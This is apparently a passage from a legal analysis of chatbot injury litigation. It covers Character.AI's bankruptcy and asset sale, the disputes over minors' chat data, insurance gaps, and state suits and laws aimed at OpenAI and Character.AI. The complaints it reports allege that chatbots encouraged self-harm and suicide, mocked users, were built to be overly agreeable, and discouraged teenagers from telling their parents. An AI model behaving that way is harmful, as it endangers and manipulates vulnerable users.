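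But those lawyers were suing AI companies before the verdict. The Lanier Law Firm, whose founder, Mark Lanier, led K.G.M.'s trial team, helped file the Shamblin suit against OpenAI the previous November. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* discussed the two sets of cases together before the first social media trial began. The verdict probably encouraged more firms to join litigation that specialists had started.

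### Why an early settlement could cost OpenAI more

Character Technologies and Google could settle all the known suits together because there were only five. At a hypothetical $10 million per case, five suits would cost $50 million to settle, 33 would cost $330 million, and the 50 that lawyers predicted in July would cost $500 million. OpenAI has far more money than Character Technologies had, but plaintiffs may therefore ask for more.

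When a company decides whether to settle, the number of future claims matters as much as the number already filed. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat before it settled, so it could expect fewer new injuries of the kind in those suits. ChatGPT still has hundreds of millions of users, and families are suing over deaths that happened after the Character.AI settlement, so OpenAI would face new claims even if it paid generously to settle the current ones.

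A win in court would also help OpenAI more than it would have helped Character Technologies and Google. If Schulman ruled that ChatGPT is not a product, the ruling would weaken the strict liability claims in all the coordinated cases at once. Character Technologies and Google could have used such a ruling in only a few suits, so the cost of an appeal would have been large relative to the benefit.

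Google settled the Character.AI cases but went to trial over YouTube, which fits this explanation because thousands of social media cases were pending. The cases differed in other ways, so the number of suits may not have been the reason.

A similar debate followed Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle with authors who had accused it of using pirated books. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI copyright litigation, suggested that the 13 or so copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft might be "too big to settle". Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Unlikely to Spur Wave of AI Copyright Deals* thought plaintiffs would need more court victories before other companies felt pressure to pay. One of them, Vivek Jayaram, would not predict a "domino effect" until the terms were public. The Anthropic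 terms soon were, which gave other authors a figure to start from, but the families suing OpenAI have no such figure from the Character.AI cases.

A company facing many cases can also have a reason to settle one of them, as Snap and TikTok did before K.G.M.'s trial. Bloomberg Government noted at the time that losing could pressure the social media companies into expensive settlements in the remaining cases.

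For OpenAI, that pressure is likely to become serious only when a judge sets a date for the first trial.

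## Who pays when the chatbot company runs out of money

A family that settles with a chatbot company or wins at trial still has to collect the money. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (No. 26-11603), nine months after it agreed in principle to settle. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that the company estimated its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million each, and planned to close the service if it could not find a buyer willing to run it.

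According to Moen, a referee had approved the last individual settlements only the day before. That was a Sunday, which suggests the parties were hurrying to finish. The company was already preparing a sale, since its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* refers to an 18 September agreement with Disney.

### What bankruptcy does to an injury claim

When a company files for Chapter 11, most lawsuits against it stop automatically, and its creditors must instead ask for a share of whatever it has. Lenders with a security interest in the company's property are paid first, up to the value of that property. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid next, then certain wages and taxes. Injured people are usually unsecured creditors, who are paid after that, alongside suppliers with unpaid bills and ahead of shareholders.

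A family that settled and received all its money before 12 October does not have to join this queue, unless someone can make it return the money. A family that settled but is still waiting for payment has to join, but it is better off than a family that never settled. It does not have to prove that a chatbot caused the harm, because Character Technologies agreed to pay it a fixed sum.

The family may also be able to collect from the other defendants. The founders and Google joined the agreement too, according to a January court filing described by ABC 17 News. If each defendant promised to cover the whole sum if the others didn't pay, one defendant's bankruptcy would not reduce what the family receives. If each promised only a share, the family could lose part of Character Technologies' share.

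People with later claims are in a worse position. They must file by the court's deadline, and some may not know they have a claim. The appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges held in *In re Grossman's* (2010), an asbestos case, that a claim arises when a person is exposed to a harmful product, even if the injury appears much later. On that reasoning, a child who used Character.AI in 2025 could have a claim in this bankruptcy before the parents suspect any harm.

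Federal law requires personal injury and wrongful death claims in a bankruptcy to be tried in district court, so a bankruptcy judge would not decide whether a chatbot caused a suicide. But a trial that costs millions of dollars makes little sense if the plaintiff can collect only a fraction of the verdict.

### Whether the families had received their money

The parties have not disclosed whether the families received their money before the bankruptcy, or who paid it. The timing offers some indirect evidence that the families had either the money or a dependable promise of it when their cases ended. Garcia's side gave notice of dismissal with prejudice three days after the bankruptcy filing, and the Texas case ended the following week. By then it was known that Character Technologies could not pay all its debts, so the families' lawyers would have been reckless to give up the claims against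 Google and the founders without one or the other.

A bankrupt company, or a trustee acting for its creditors, can sometimes recover a payment the company made in the 90 days before the filing, which here means since 14 July 2026. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying some creditors in full and leaving nothing for the rest. It applies if the company used its own property to pay an existing debt while insolvent, and the creditor received more than it would have in a liquidation. The law presumes that the company was insolvent during those 90 days.

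A settlement payment could meet all these conditions. The first reported court approval came only in July, so any payment may well have fallen within the 90 days.

The risk to a family's settlement money would then depend on who paid it. Suppose a family received $10 million in September, with $6 million from Google and $4 million from Character Technologies. Google's $6 million would generally be safe because it never belonged to the bankrupt company. The same is usually true of money from a liability insurer. Only the other $4 million would be at risk, and a family that returned it could claim the same amount as an unsecured creditor.

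There is no public sign that anyone has tried to recover money from the families.

### Computing costs and legal costs

Character.AI's public statement put legal trouble first among the causes of the bankruptcy. But the company told the bankruptcy court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

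The best evidence is a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The technology news site 404 Media published figures from the declaration, and Bot Mutiny summarises them. The monthly averages for 2026 are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | About $7.0 million |
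| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Highest subscription revenue | $2.8 million |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

In 2026, computing alone cost more per month than the company had earned in its best month. If it had earned that much every month and paid only for computing and staff, it would still have lost about $4.2 million a month. Legal bills added to the loss, but the business was failing even without them. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company acknowledged this in its filings.

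The lawsuits may have done more damage by making it harder for Character.AI to raise money. Koebler argues that other AI companies also lose money on computing but have kept finding investors or can rely on advertising income. A company facing unpredictable injury claims is a less attractive investment. Adams also said that many employees had left because they doubted the company would survive. Still, the bankruptcy does not prove that product liability claims can destroy a successful chatbot business, because Character.AI was not making money.

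Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, which fits the company's own estimate but does not show how much it owed to injured users. The company's schedules, the lists of assets and creditors that a bankrupt company must file, would give a clearer picture of its debts, but it had not filed them when it made its first requests to the court.

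### How a sale "free and clear" works

Bankruptcy law lets a company sell its assets "free and clear", which means that the buyer does not take on most of the old claims against it. Few buyers would pay much for a chatbot service if an unknown number of injury suits came with it. The Character.AI sale follows these steps:

1. An initial bidder, known as a stalking horse, sets a minimum price. Disney did this for a licence to the company's technology on 13 October, and another buyer did it for the platform in November.
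2. The judge approves the rules for the auction, which he did on 4 November.
3. Creditors and others can object to the sale. The general deadline was 18 November.
4. Competing bidders make offers. Their deadline was 24 November, and the auction followed on 1 December.
5. The judge holds a hearing and decides whether to approve the winning bids.
6. The buyers pay and take the assets. The old claims attach to the money instead.

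A family whose child was injured before the sale can then seek a share of the cash but ordinarily cannot sue the new owner. The appeals court that covers Delaware has read the rule broadly. In a 2003 case, it let American Airlines buy the assets of the failing Trans World Airlines free of employees' discrimination claims.

This protection has limits. A buyer is responsible for what it does after the sale, so a child harmed by the new owner's chatbots in 2027 could sue the new owner. People also need fair notice before they lose their rights. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York refused to let the new General Motors use its 2009 sale order against drivers with faulty ignition switches, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not told them.

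Character Technologies posted its sale notice on its blog, where parents who never knew their child had an account are unlikely to have read it. If they discover an injury later, they could cite the New York ruling to argue that the sale order should not bind them, but Delaware courts would not have to follow that ruling.

### The auction and the debts

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform. It was formed in Delaware on 13 November, a day before Character Technologies presented its $10 million opening bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character Technologies tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, after the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. After the auction, Dent (2026) still called the buyer a "mystery company" in *Character.AI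 reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*.

The company announced the auction results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid included $24.7 million in cash.

| Buyer | What it would get | Price |
|---|---|---|
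| Smirks and Pangs | The app, website, brand, AI models, 58 infrastructure contracts and user accounts, except those of under-18s | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
| Disney | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to some intellectual property, and certain claims belonging to the company | $20 million |

The company did not say which claims Disney would get. They could be claims against Disney itself, which had accused Character.AI of using its characters without permission. A bankrupt company can also sell its right to recover earlier payments, so families who settled would want to know whether Disney would get that right.

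Together the two bids include $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of the company's debts. Unsecured creditors will probably not get all of it. If the company kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month, it would lose $21 million to $24 million between the filing and the expected completion of the sales around 31 December. Bankruptcy lawyers and advisers also get paid before unsecured creditors.

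The next table shows what unsecured creditors might receive for each dollar owed if the company has no secured lenders and no other assets. The $25 million in costs is invented.

| Costs paid first | Cash left | If debts are $50 million | If debts are $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $44.7 million | 89 cents | 45 cents |
| $25 million | $19.7 million | 39 cents | 20 cents |

On these assumptions, a family owed $5 million by Character Technologies alone would receive between about $1 million and $4.5 million. New injury claims would reduce everyone's share. The non-cash part of the platform bid might increase it a little, for instance if the buyer takes over some of the company's debts.

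A bankruptcy plan can set money aside for consumers. The DNA-testing company 23andMe won approval in 2025 for a plan with up to $62 million to resolve data breach claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Nets Approval for Bankruptcy Plan With Data Breach Deals* (2025). Character Technologies mentioned no such fund for injured users when it announced the auction result.

### The states' objections

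Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would have to address, including child safety and age checks (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). The coalition did not oppose a sale at that stage.

The buyer's privacy promises would end when Character.AI's $10 million sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) likewise found no privacy limits on the buyer in the deal. The first bid also covered the company's accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

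In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. They said it would transfer chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, along with risk scores for users the company had flagged (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026)). They also pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information. According to The News International, they wanted the buyer to keep the company's original privacy commitments.

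Under US bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal information would break the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy, the judge cannot approve it until an independent ombudsman has been appointed and the judge has considered whether the sale would violate other laws.

The company has since given way on the most sensitive point, announcing on 2 December that it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to Smirks and Pangs. It rejected the description of the deal as a sale to a "data buyer", because the new owner would keep running the service. But the exclusion covers only users the company knows are minors. If a 15-year-old registered with a false date of birth and the later age checks missed them, the company could still transfer their chats as an adult's.

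The company also did not explain what would happen to the data minors left behind. Deleting it would protect their privacy but could destroy a child's best evidence in a later injury claim. A court could order the company to preserve the records without letting the buyer use them.

Judge Brendan Shannon had not ruled on the sales by 5 December and had moved the hearing from 3–4 December to 7–8 December. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

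### Google's deal and its part in the settlement

The auction raised a small fraction of the roughly $2.7 billion in Google's August 2024 licensing deal. Dozens of other employees followed the founders back to Google, according to Harrison Dupré. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and that De Freitas joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist. Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

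Google did not buy Character Technologies, which kept the chatbot service, its users and the responsibility for any injuries. Press reports at the time said much of Google's money went to buying out the company's investors, so that money was not available to pay creditors in 2026.

Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid to its shareholders, but this would be difficult here. Federal bankruptcy law covers payments from the past two years, which just excludes August 2024. Delaware law generally covers four years, but creditors would have to show that the payments left the company insolvent or badly short of capital, and a separate rule protects many share purchases made through banks.

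Google's decision to join the settlement is therefore more important than it seemed in January. Its parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so it could easily have covered the families' settlements even if Character Technologies paid nothing. A family that had settled only with Character Technologies would have had to rely on the auction.

Google could also compete with injured users for the auction money. If it paid part of Character Technologies' share of the settlement, it could ask the bankruptcy court for reimbursement. Being a co-defendant would not by itself bar Google's claim, but the court would have to reject it while the payment was only a future possibility. Unpaid bills for cloud computing could give Google another claim. Whether Google has either claim depends on contracts that the companies have not made public.

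A later family can still sue Google, because a bankruptcy does not normally stop lawsuits against other companies. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, also means a bankruptcy plan cannot release Google from those claims without the claimants' consent. But the family would have to prove Google's own liability. Conway had allowed Garcia to try to prove it, but had not found Google liable.

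Adams told the court that Character.AI had stopped developing its own foundation models and had begun adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download. A family whose child used one of these newer models may therefore find it harder to argue that Google's technology was a defective component.

Some later plaintiffs have focused on the founders rather than Google. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants, but not Google.

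### Whether investors and suppliers should pay

Legal scholars have long worried about companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets could spend $10 million on a safety measure that would remove a 10% chance of causing $500 million in injuries. The measure would prevent $50 million of harm on average. But the company can't lose more than its $50 million, so it has a financial reason not to spend $10 million on a measure that would save it only $5 million on average.

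Making investors or suppliers pay the rest would change that calculation. In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders cover a company's unpaid injury claims in proportion to their shares. Investors would then have a reason to ask about age checks before funding a companion chatbot. The Character.AI case makes the proposal more appealing, because early investors reportedly sold at a profit while people with later claims may recover very little.

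The usual reply is that limited liability makes ordinary investment possible. Someone who buys 1% of a start-up cannot supervise its engineers and would be reluctant to invest if a jury could later demand more than the original stake. Losing such investors would hurt small companies most, since Google can pay for its own chatbots. In Garcia, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress raised a similar worry about suppliers.

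This reply is convincing for passive investors and for suppliers that sell every customer the same service, but much less so for a company that helps design a product and knows it is dangerous. The law already makes that distinction, since a shareholder can be liable for its own wrongful acts even when it is not responsible for the company's. It is difficult to say which description fits Google.

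When a company goes bankrupt, much of the money for its creditors can come from its owners. Purdue's bankruptcy plan will pay creditors at least $7.4 billion, including more than $6.5 billion from settlements with members of the Sackler family, who owned the company (Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Bankruptcy Plan, Sackler Settlement Clear Legal Hurdles* (2025)). The comparison with Google is limited because Google licensed Character.AI's technology but did not own the company.

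Lawmakers could instead require chatbot companies to carry enough insurance to pay injured users. The US already requires this of interstate trucking companies, most of which must have at least $750,000 in liability coverage. Insurers would also have a reason to check a chatbot's safety before covering it.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. WR Berkley's proposed wording was especially broad and would exclude claims over almost any actual or alleged use of AI.

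Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, also prepared exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury from a general liability policy, which a business would normally rely on if its product hurt someone. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so the exclusions alone do not show how many chatbot companies have lost cover.

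A chatbot company may have gaps in its insurance even if its policies don't specifically exclude AI. Technology companies often buy insurance against professional errors, but it commonly excludes bodily injury. General liability policies usually cover accidents, and an insurer can argue that a suit over deliberate design choices is not about an accident. Evidence that a company knowingly made its chatbot addictive would therefore strengthen a family's case but also give the insurer a reason not to pay.

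Some insurers see a market in these risks. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when AI tools perform badly. These policies mainly protect businesses from the cost of mistakes, such as a customer service chatbot giving wrong information, so they are weak evidence that anyone would insure a companion chatbot against claims over a child's suicide.

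Large AI companies also have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would fall short of the hypothetical $330 million cost of settling the 33 coordinated California suits. Unlike Character Technologies, OpenAI could pay the difference from its own funds.

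## What state lawsuits and new laws do that a private settlement cannot

Families who sue a chatbot company can settle before any judge decides whether the company was liable. Some commentators, including Stan in a comparison with the tobacco litigation, therefore expect state governments and legislatures to answer the questions that private cases leave open. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), attorneys general have moved "from inquiries to enforcement". By late October 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, and Kentucky had sued Character Technologies.

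Unlike the Character.AI settlement, state lawsuits can make evidence public and ask a judge to order changes to a product. But the claims a state can most easily win do not require a court to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether it caused the alleged harm, and most of the new laws do not resolve those questions either.

### Why a family's settlement does not bind a state

Kentucky sued on 8 January 2026, the day after the parties in Garcia told the Florida court about their deal. The settlement did not prevent the suit, because Kentucky was not a party to it and was enforcing its own laws. The Kentucky Attorney General is suing in a "sovereign and parens patriae capacity". Parens patriae (Latin for "parent of the country") is the doctrine that lets a state sue to protect its residents' general welfare.

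The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in EEOC v. Waffle House (2002). An employee had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with his employer. The Court held that his agreement did not bind the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, because the agency had its own right to sue. The Court also said that courts should prevent anyone from recovering twice for the same loss. By the same logic, a state could seek penalties for the conduct that Garcia alleged, but probably not a second payment for her loss.

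An attorney general can usually demand documents from a company before suing it. Several states began investigating Character.AI because of Garcia's 2024 lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Garcia's settlement did not end those investigations.

### What a state has to prove

Most of the state suits rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers even though its own tests show that the chatbot often encourages self-harm. A state can generally win by proving that the advertisement was likely to mislead reasonable parents about something important. The state does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, although evidence of a death could help show that the danger was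 real.

| | Family's injury suit | State's consumer protection suit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The injured person, or the family of someone who died | The attorney general |
| Main thing to prove | A defective product or a careless company | An unfair or deceptive practice |
| Causation | The defect or carelessness caused this person's injury | Usually no need to prove an individual injury to win penalties or a court order |
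| What the plaintiff can win | Compensation and sometimes punitive damages | Civil penalties, repayment of profits, orders to change the product |
| Who gets the money | The family and its lawyers | Mostly the state, though some laws allow refunds to consumers |

A deception claim also avoids two defences that Character Technologies raised against Garcia. Consumer protection laws cover both products and services, so the court does not need to classify the chatbot as one or the other. The court can also judge what the company said about its chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot's output is speech, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

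The company can reply that its safety claims were puffery, meaning too vague to be true or false. "Safety is our highest priority" may be puffery, but a court can check whether the company kept a promise to alert parents. A state can also claim that a design was unfair, even if the company never lied about it. An unfairness claim is closer to a family's design claim, and the speech defence is stronger against it than against a claim of deception.

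The amount a state can win depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Kentucky's law allows a penalty of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. If a company misled the parents of 10,000 children and each child counted as one violation, the maximum would be $20 million. If the court counted 50 misleading advertisements instead, the maximum would be $100,000.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

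Kentucky was the first state to sue over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state accuses Character Technologies and its founders of deceiving consumers about safety, unfairly collecting children's data, violating two sets of privacy protections and unjustly enriching themselves. One of the privacy laws took effect only a week before the suit.

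Kentucky's complaint calls Character.AI "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product", but none of its five counts is a product liability claim. The state could therefore win without a court ruling on whether the app is legally a product.

Kentucky also argues that the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors did not solve the problem. It alleges that children could still bypass the age checks, and that the ban's replacement feature, Stories, showed minors scenes of explicit relationships and violence between characters. The Attorney General says the company could withdraw these voluntary measures "at any time", which a court order could prevent.

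In response, Character.AI said it was reviewing the allegations and had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for minors, LegalReader reports.

Kentucky blacked out many of its allegations in January, when it asked the court to seal the full complaint. Attorney General Russell Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The unredacted complaint describes 2025 conversations in which chatbots allegedly insulted a user's appearance, recommended dangerous weight loss, and encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. It also cites a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, in which a user complained that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and urged them to kill themselves.

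The email could show that the company had received a warning, which would help a family as well as a state. The conversations are harder to assess because, as Horwitz notes, it is unclear how they came about and the filing does not give every user's age, though it alleges that some were children. If investigators wrote some of the users' messages, the transcripts would show what the app could do but not that it had injured anyone. That would be a serious gap in a family's case, though much less of a problem for Kentucky.

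Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy five days after Kentucky published these details. Bankruptcy law generally lets a government continue a suit that enforces consumer protection or safety laws, but the government can collect a money judgment from the company only through the bankruptcy process. The founders are not bankrupt. No court has reported a ruling on whether Kentucky's claims are valid.

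### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman, seeking to hold him personally liable. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's website describing ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", a claim the state argues was untrue (Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). The state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide.

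Florida is suing OpenAI over much more than deceptive advertising. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists ten counts, including negligence, fraud, public nuisance, and strict liability for design defect and failure to warn. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state has asked the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent.

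OpenAI first tried to move Florida's case from state court to federal court. Florida claims, in part, that OpenAI violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires websites to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. Florida argues that the violation was an unfair practice under state law. OpenAI argued that the suit therefore raised federal questions (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)).

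In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court. The judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. The judge also rejected an argument based on complete preemption, a rare doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). The ruling decided only which court will hear the case, so OpenAI can still contest every claim.

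The state courts could now decide whether a chatbot is a product under strict liability law, a question that Garcia's settlement left unanswered. If the dispute over ChatGPT reached the Florida Supreme Court, that court's ruling would bind the state's trial courts, and federal judges would have to follow it when applying Florida law. OpenAI is already contesting the point in the private suits over the Florida State University shooting, Law360 reports.

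But a court might never reach that question. A state suing as parens patriae normally needs an interest of its own, beyond those of the injured people, so OpenAI could argue that strict liability claims belong to the users who were hurt. Public nuisance is also a risky theory. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

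On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed the request as under deliberation. To grant it, the judge would have to consider whether Florida is likely to win, so the ruling could be the first time a judge assesses the state's evidence, long before a trial.

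### Nine more states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. The eight states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and reliable when it was neither. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more.

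The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, reinforced delusions and damaged critical thinking. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or the authorities what they have told the chatbot (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Montana also alleges that OpenAI violated the state's privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

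The states also argue that OpenAI created a false impression of safety. They point to its original non-profit status, an allegedly broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and ratings of its app as suitable from age 12 or 13. These allegations concern what OpenAI told the public, so a court could test them against internal records without reading any user's conversations.

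OpenAI said it had "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. These figures describe typical users, so they do not rebut an allegation about a small number of teenagers who talk to it for hours.

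The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. Such a restriction would not obviously correct a misleading claim about child safety, and a judge in a consumer case would have little guidance on what counts as proof of alignment.

Texas followed on 23 October, suing OpenAI and Altman under the state's deceptive practices law and the SCOPE Act, a law on children's online safety (Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026). Attorney General Ken Paxton wants OpenAI to block minors and to get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). No reported ruling in any of the ten states' suits has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

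### Objections to state lawsuits

Most states elect their attorneys general, and critics can question their motives. Klibanoff notes that Paxton was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, and that Texas had taken no action over Musk's chatbot, Grok. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans, whereas 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Political motives may affect which companies a state sues and which remedies it demands, but they do not make the allegations false.

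OpenAI's complaint about rules for "just one company" has some merit. An injunction would bind OpenAI but let its competitors keep a similar design, and courts in ten states could order incompatible changes to the same chatbot. Families also have reason to be disappointed, because penalties go mainly to the state. And a state can settle before a court rules, as the states did with Meta in August.

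EPIC, which campaigns for digital privacy, makes the best argument for using existing law in the meantime: "No law has an AI exemption." A state can prosecute a false safety claim without waiting for a legislature to define a chatbot.

The FTC has similar powers nationally. In an inquiry it opened in September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Google's parent company, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used its power to study an industry, which let it require answers without accusing the companies of breaking the law. The FTC can use what it learns to bring a case, but like the states, it would be enforcing consumer protection law, and it cannot award a family damages for a death.

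### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, which Steve Padilla worked on with Garcia, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and some video game characters. Character.AI clearly fits this definition. ChatGPT probably does too, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company markets it, but OpenAI could dispute that.

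The company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not offer the chatbot unless it has a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it must publish the details. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

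Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The fees make smaller cases worth bringing. In a suicide case, however, the family would still have to prove that the violation caused the death.

If a company has no protocol and its chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the violation is obvious, and the family can concentrate on proving causation. But if the company has a reasonable protocol that fails in one conversation, it can argue that it complied with SB 243. The family would then have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability claims, which the law expressly leaves in place.

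SB 243 does not specify whether a chatbot is a product. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This weakens the argument that nobody is responsible for a reply no engineer chose, but companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Child safety advocates thought SB 243 was too weak, while technology companies thought it was too broad. Common Sense Media withdrew its support after late amendments narrowed the bill. The extra duties towards minors apply only if a company knows a user's age, which gives it a reason not to find out. Trade groups thought the bill's definition of a companion chatbot could cover general-purpose chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion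 chatbots foreseeably capable of causing certain harms, because he feared it would amount to a complete ban for minors.

### The AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, about two weeks after Garcia testified to the Senate. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Harm would include mental anguish as well as physical injury, and companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability.

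If this had been the law when Garcia sued, Character Technologies could not have argued that its app was a service, but it could still have disputed causation and raised a First Amendment defense.

Opponents of broad AI liability say it could make developers withdraw useful features, and small companies would struggle to defend suits over unpredictable output. The concern about losing features is reasonable for a general chatbot that answers medical questions, but less persuasive for a companion app that could have checked children's ages. A definition that covers all AI systems also treats a chatbot and a factory inspection tool alike, although only the chatbot raises serious questions about speech.

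The GUARD Act, as Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify every user's age and make chatbots disclose regularly that they are not human. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that encouraged suicide could face a fine of up to $100,000. The bill relies on public enforcement, so it would do little to help families win compensation.

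Its age checks would require adults to identify themselves too, which creates a privacy risk. Its ban also raises a First Amendment problem. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court's 2025 decision upholding age checks on pornographic websites gives Congress more room, but it concerned material that states may keep from children. Most conversations with an AI companion are not in that category.

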